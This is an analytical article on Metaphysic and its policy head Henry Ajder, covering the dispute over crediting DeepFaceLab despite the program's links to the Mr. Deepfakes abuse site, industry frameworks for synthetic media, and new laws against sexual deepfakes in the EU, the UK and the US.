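At its launch in June 2021, Metaphysic said it prohibited content it knew was designed to mislead or deceive, as Douglas reported. The company announced this rule before any record of Ajder in the job. Like Graham's definition of malicious deepfakes, the rule depends on intent, so only the separate consent rule would exclude a sexual deepfake that its maker openly calls fake. It also covers only deception the company knows about. A studio that makes each video itself will generally know what the client wants, but a platform with thousands of users will know only what it checks.

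In an unsigned statement from 2022, Metaphysic said it aimed to build its own versions of all the software it used and to keep third parties out of them, so that nobody could use its tools "without moderation and restriction". It had 15 people working on this. It also asked for regulation "now", and said there was no single solution. Closed software lets a company refuse a user, which developers of open-source tools cannot do. Whether the company refuses the right people depends on its moderation, and the statement gave no details of that.

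### The Partnership on AI's framework

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, campaigners and researchers, produced the kind of written guidance that Synthetic Futures lacked. Its *PAI Developing Ethical Guidelines for Synthetic Media* announced that WITNESS, Adobe and Microsoft would lead the work. The resulting framework, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, came out in February 2023 and gives separate guidance to those who build the technology, those who create content with it and those who distribute the content. The Creative Process called Ajder a lead adviser on the framework.

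It is voluntary, but participants had to explain themselves publicly. In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) reviewed case studies from 11 organisations, including three that had taken part in Synthetic Futures: Synthesia, Respeecher and D-ID. Synthesia checks videos before releasing them to customers, and sorts requests into the obviously harmful, the obviously harmless and a "gray zone". It described blocking misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency. CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, considered using AI to hide a news source's identity but decided against it, partly because the supplier took too little responsibility for how customers used its software.

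Specific cases like these give outsiders something to criticise, which a general pledge does not. But the cases are the organisations' own accounts, and both reviewers work for the Partnership on AI. Leibowicz and Cardona acknowledge that voluntary commitments alone will not guarantee that companies document their difficult decisions.

They also recommend labelling creative work, because it can mislead people by accident, as the Cruise videos did. Respeecher objected that an obvious label on a character's voice could spoil a film. Provenance data partly avoids this problem because it is stored in the file and need not appear on screen. In an interview with The Creative Process from about 2024, Ajder compared detection software, hidden watermarks and provenance data. Detection software gives only a probability, and different programs can disagree. Compressing a file can damage its watermark.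 Ajder thought provenance data under the C2PA standard was the most promising, because cryptography makes its record the most secure. He also advised the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard.

The method depends on cooperation between AI toolmakers and platforms. TikTok and the dating app Bumble told the Partnership on AI that such data would help them if toolmakers adopted it widely. D-ID had written in its pledge article that a digital watermark is "close to useless" unless the main platforms read it.

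### Labelling becomes law

Some of these rules are no longer voluntary. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021) warned that the technology was becoming cheaper and more accessible "by the day". According to The Japan Times, Parliament's researchers also suggested that the law should hold developers and distributors responsible, as well as abusers. The EU's AI Act took a narrower approach, requiring anyone who uses an AI system professionally to produce a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. If the work is clearly artistic or satirical, they may do so in a way that does not spoil it. *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026) described EU labelling as binding by September 2026.

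Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had already questioned this approach in the 2021 Reuters report, asking whether awareness that content is manipulated "does enough to stop the harmful impact". Awareness may prevent much of the harm from a misleading advertisement, but it does very little about a sexual deepfake, because the woman's face is still in the video even if a caption says it is fake.

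## The DeepFaceLab dispute: industry work and research on harm

Metaphysic did not make sexual deepfakes, but Chris Umé had built the Tom Cruise videos with DeepFaceLab, a free, open-source face-swapping program that many makers of sexual deepfakes also used. He told Fortune in March 2021 that his deepfakes were based on the program. In May 2022 his use of it became the subject of a public dispute, in which Graham and Ajder gave different answers.

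### From the Cruise videos to an abuse site

The dispute began with *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’*, an investigation by Vice's technology site, Motherboard. Umé had posted a video on his YouTube channel about how he made the Cruise clips, and below it he linked to DeepFaceLab's page on GitHub, where programmers share code. That page directed people to Mr. Deepfakes, then the largest site for sexual deepfakes, for the program's main guide and collections of face pictures. Mr. Deepfakes had a library of videos and a forum where members taught one another.

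DeepFaceLab appealed to both amateurs and professionals. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFaceLab*, compare it to a point-and-shoot camera. The simpler of its two designs is the usual shared-encoder model, which carries over too little of the lighting in the performer's footage. The other gives the decoder extra information drawn only from that footage. In a test on 500 videos, the program matched head positions much better than two older programs, with an average error of 1.12 against 4.75 and 6.01. The authors also say it preserved expressions better, but one of the older programs beat it in their own measurements.

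In their introduction, Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that people may use deepfakes for harassment and misinformation. Their section on the program's broader impact covers only its value to entertainment and the hope that better fakes will lead to better detectors. That hope has some support, since a detection competition run by Facebook and Microsoft used data made with their methods. But the paper does not mention pornography. In September 2021, though, a member of the program's group on Discord, a chat service, said that placing the main guide beside a huge library of sexual deepfakes looked like encouragement. Another member replied by promising to make more of them.

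Vice went too far in concluding that nobody could support DeepFaceLab without "actively supporting non-consensual porn". The description fits Nikolay Chervoniy, a developer who, according to Vice, helped users who were clearly making sexual deepfakes. It doesn't fit everyone who credited the program, and Vice did not report that Umé had paid the project or written code for it. Vice said it had never seen him discuss pornography with the program's community and had no reason to believe that he had ever made a sexual deepfake, and it noted that he had repeatedly spoken against the practice. It is much harder to answer the narrower criticism that Umé was sending a large and mostly innocent audience to a page that promoted an abuse site.

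### What Umé contributed

The DeepFaceLab paper's entry on a public server for unreviewed research listed both Umé and "Mr. Dpfks", the name used by the operator of the abuse site. The June 2021 version of the paper itself omits the operator but includes Umé, with the email address of his effects business.

Kunlin Liu, the doctoral researcher who submitted the paper, told Vice that both men had contributed to the software project but not to the paper. He said the operator had contributed by running a huge forum about the program. He also said he had taken both names off the paper but forgotten to update the server. He was wrong about Umé, whose name was still on the paper.

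Metaphysic gave two incompatible accounts of Umé's involvement. Graham said that Umé had done "some product testing" but written no code, and that someone had probably put his name on the paper at random. After publication, a spokesperson said that Umé had "never engaged in product testing" for DeepFaceLab. According to the spokesperson, Umé had only given the authors permission in April 2020 to use images from his earlier work, and had since asked them to remove his name.

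Graham was describing events from before he joined the company, so he may have been mistaken, and the spokesperson had more time to check. But Liu's statement that Umé contributed to the project fits Graham's version better. Metaphysic declined to make Umé available for an interview, and the contradiction remains unresolved.

Graham also said of the program's developers, "We actively don't have anything to do with these people." But Umé belonged to their Discord group, where he was one of a handful of members with the title "deepfaker". He joked there with the lead developer in January 2021. He appears to have left after Vice interviewed Graham. Another Metaphysic employee was still a member when Vice's article came out.

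Graham said of DeepFaceLab itself that the company had "moved away from that substantively". Vice pointed to two counterexamples, the Belgian football advertisement and a video that Umé posted in January 2022 with a credit and a link to DeepFaceLab. The advertisement is weak evidence because Metaphysic had made it by August 2021. The video shows that Umé was still promoting the program, but not necessarily that the company still depended on it.

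### Should a company credit the tool?

Graham defended the links by saying that it is ethical to credit the people whose software one uses. He said that a credit was not an endorsement and that nobody could now withdraw the open-source code. A company spokesperson took the same position, calling such credits "industry standard".

Ajder, who was still Metaphysic's head of policy, spoke to Vice for the same article and was much harsher. He called the person behind DeepFaceLab "abhorrent" for associating the project with abuse sites, and said "it makes me sick, to be honest". He granted that what Graham said was "true on one level", but raised the question of whether "we should be trying to starve this person of any oxygen" and answered "Absolutely." The article shortens the quotation here, so it is unclear which of Graham's arguments he accepted.

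The two answers conflict more over links than over credit. Umé could have acknowledged the developers by naming their program without sending his audience to its page. Ajder did not say that Umé should remove the links, but it is hard to see how else Metaphysic could have followed his advice.

Removing them would probably have had little direct effect, because DeepFaceLab was already famous. Professional users could have helped more by writing a good guide to the software. When Vice asked Chervoniy why the project relied on an abuse site for its guide, he said that the site's forum had the most complete one. A good guide published elsewhere by a group of well-known effects artists would not have stopped people who wanted to make sexual deepfakes, but it would have given everyone else less reason to visit the site.

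### The promise of closed software

The company's fullest written response to the problem was its unsigned post about a safer synthetic media landscape, which announced the plan for proprietary tools. The post is undated, but it mentions an EU decision of 23 April 2022 and Kendrick Lamar's "The Heart Part 5", whose deepfake video came out on 8 May, so the company finished it that month at the earliest. In it, Metaphysic says it uses "a number of proprietary and open-source software tools", nearly the same words that its spokesperson gave Vice after publication. The post was therefore probably a response to the investigation or to the reporters' questions beforehand, though it names neither Vice nor DeepFaceLab.

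Metaphysic acknowledged in the post that open-source face-swapping tools make harmful content more likely, because they let non-professionals produce it. It said building its own tools had "always been" its goal, though a few sentences earlier it had said no company has the resources to create its own versions of all the software it uses. The company may have meant to replace only the specialised programs and keep general ones, such as those that manage servers. That would be sensible, but the company didn't say in the post which programs it would replace or when.

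Closed tools would address part of the objection. Metaphysic would no longer need DeepFaceLab, so it would have no reason to credit the program, test it or talk to its developers. People who make sexual deepfakes would also not get Metaphysic's own improvements. But they could still use the existing program, and Metaphysic would already have benefited from it.

Closed tools would also make the company harder to check. Reporters could trace the connection to DeepFaceLab because Umé had publicly credited it. If a company builds on open code without disclosing it, outsiders may never find out. Closed tools could also deprive researchers of the high-quality fakes they need to train detectors. Metaphysic could have addressed both concerns by listing the outside software it used and sharing sample videos with those researchers, but the post didn't promise to do either.

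### The end of the site and the new laws

Mr. Deepfakes closed in May 2025. According to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), a notice on the site said a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that lost data made it impossible to continue. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the provider and its reasons were unknown. Congress had passed a law against nonconsensual deepfake porn a week earlier, and journalists in several countries were investigating the site's owner, but neither has been confirmed as a cause. CBC News then identified an Ontario hospital pharmacist as the person who had run the site, according to The Logic's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site*.

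In its 2022 post, Metaphysic supported laws against what it called image abuse. It wanted the UK to treat sexual deepfakes similarly to "revenge porn", which became a crime there in 2015. It also discussed a proposed EU rule that would have required porn sites to verify the phone number and email address of anyone who uploaded a video, and to employ human moderators. The EU dropped that rule in April 2022.

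British law has since gone further than the company asked. The 2015 offence required an intention to cause distress, but the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime in England and Wales to share a sexual deepfake without the subject's consent, whatever the motive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended this to making one, or asking someone else to make one, even if nobody shares it. That offence took effect in February 2026.

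The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, covers publication but not private creation. For images of adults, it applies if the publisher intended harm or the publication caused harm, including psychological harm. It therefore covers some cases that Graham's intent-based definition of malicious deepfakes left out. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

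American authorities have begun to seize deepfake sites. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported federal seizures in June. In September, New York prosecutors seized the domains of 12 more sites, which had used the faces and bodies of about 1,200 people, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026).

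The New York case began with a complaint from one woman. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reported that prosecutors relied on a state law and had charged no one. The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said many other sites were still operating and that he was especially interested in the companies that host them. His interest in hosts resembles Ajder's 2021 proposal to make abuse harder by acting against the services abusers rely on. The closure of Mr. Deepfakes suggests this approach can work, since losing one supplier was apparently enough to end the largest site of its kind. However, the owner of a seized domain can open another. Most of the people shown on the 12 sites were public figures, but Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, reported that Bragg's office also knew of domestic violence cases in which partners had threatened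 to release deepfakes of their victims.

None of these laws punishes a company for crediting a program. Whether Metaphysic should have done so remained a matter of company policy, which was Ajder's field.

### Working for a company while studying its harms

Ajder came closest to explaining how his two roles fitted together in the Vice interview. He said that for four years his work had "been focused on trying to fight malicious uses" of the technology, and that he had worked with victims, and with governments on legislation. Those years included his time at Metaphysic, so he seems to have seen the job as part of the same effort. He did not explain in the article why a company that made deepfakes was a good place for that work. Asked about his job title, he told TechInformed (2024) only, "I wear a lot of different hats."

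There is a good general case for such a move, because someone inside a company can object to a project before it starts, whereas an outside researcher usually learns of it after release. Ajder also kept working on harm while employed at Metaphysic, as the "Just Joking!" report shows. In an article about the company, he condemned the developer of a program it had used. An adviser hired only to reassure the public would probably have repeated Graham's answer.

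The evidence that Ajder changed the company's conduct is much weaker. He was head of policy by autumn 2021, when anyone who opened DeepFaceLab's page could see its connection to the abuse site. Even so, Umé posted another link to the program in January 2022. According to the company, Umé asked to have his name removed from the paper only after learning from Vice that the site's operator was listed beside him. He seems to have left the Discord group at about the same time. These changes followed questions from journalists. Ajder may have argued for them earlier in private, or helped bring about the move to closed software, but no public record confirms either.

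The company's use of his reputation is better documented. Graham described Ajder to Vice as the world's leading expert on the ethics of deepfakes, and pointed to Synthetic Futures when asked about DeepFaceLab. In a promotional post, Metaphysic said it was "very proud" that Ajder, its head of policy, was presenting a BBC radio series on synthetic media. Vice also used his research in its case against the company, citing his finding that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic.

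A critic who works for a company can influence it even as the company borrows his credibility. The company benefits from his name only while people trust him, which gives him some power to demand changes. He loses that power if he cannot disagree in public or if readers don't know who employs him. Ajder did disagree in public over DeepFaceLab. The published excerpt from "Just Joking!" was a worse example because it assessed the Cruise videos without mentioning his job at Metaphysic.

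Ajder has since advised many organisations. His speaking agency, Champions Speakers, lists Meta from 2022, Adobe and the UK Home Office from 2023, and Synthesia and GetReal from 2025. Synthesia sells AI-generated video. Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* describes how the company seeks consent from the people whose likenesses it uses. GetReal, by contrast, combats deepfakes and impersonation. Hany Farid helped develop the firm, which raised $17.5 million, according to SecurityWeek's *GetReal Security Raises $17.5 Million to Tackle Gen-AI Threats*.

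Advising both kinds of company lets Ajder see how people make deepfakes and how others try to catch them. It may also make him less dependent on either kind. Customers' worry about deepfakes helps firms that sell protection and hurts firms that sell generated video. But both do better if commercial synthetic media keeps growing and businesses pay for safeguards, so having clients on both sides doesn't make an adviser neutral about the industry. In the 2024 interview, which took place before the date the agency gives for his work with GetReal, Ajder told TechInformed that no detection tool "gets it right every time".
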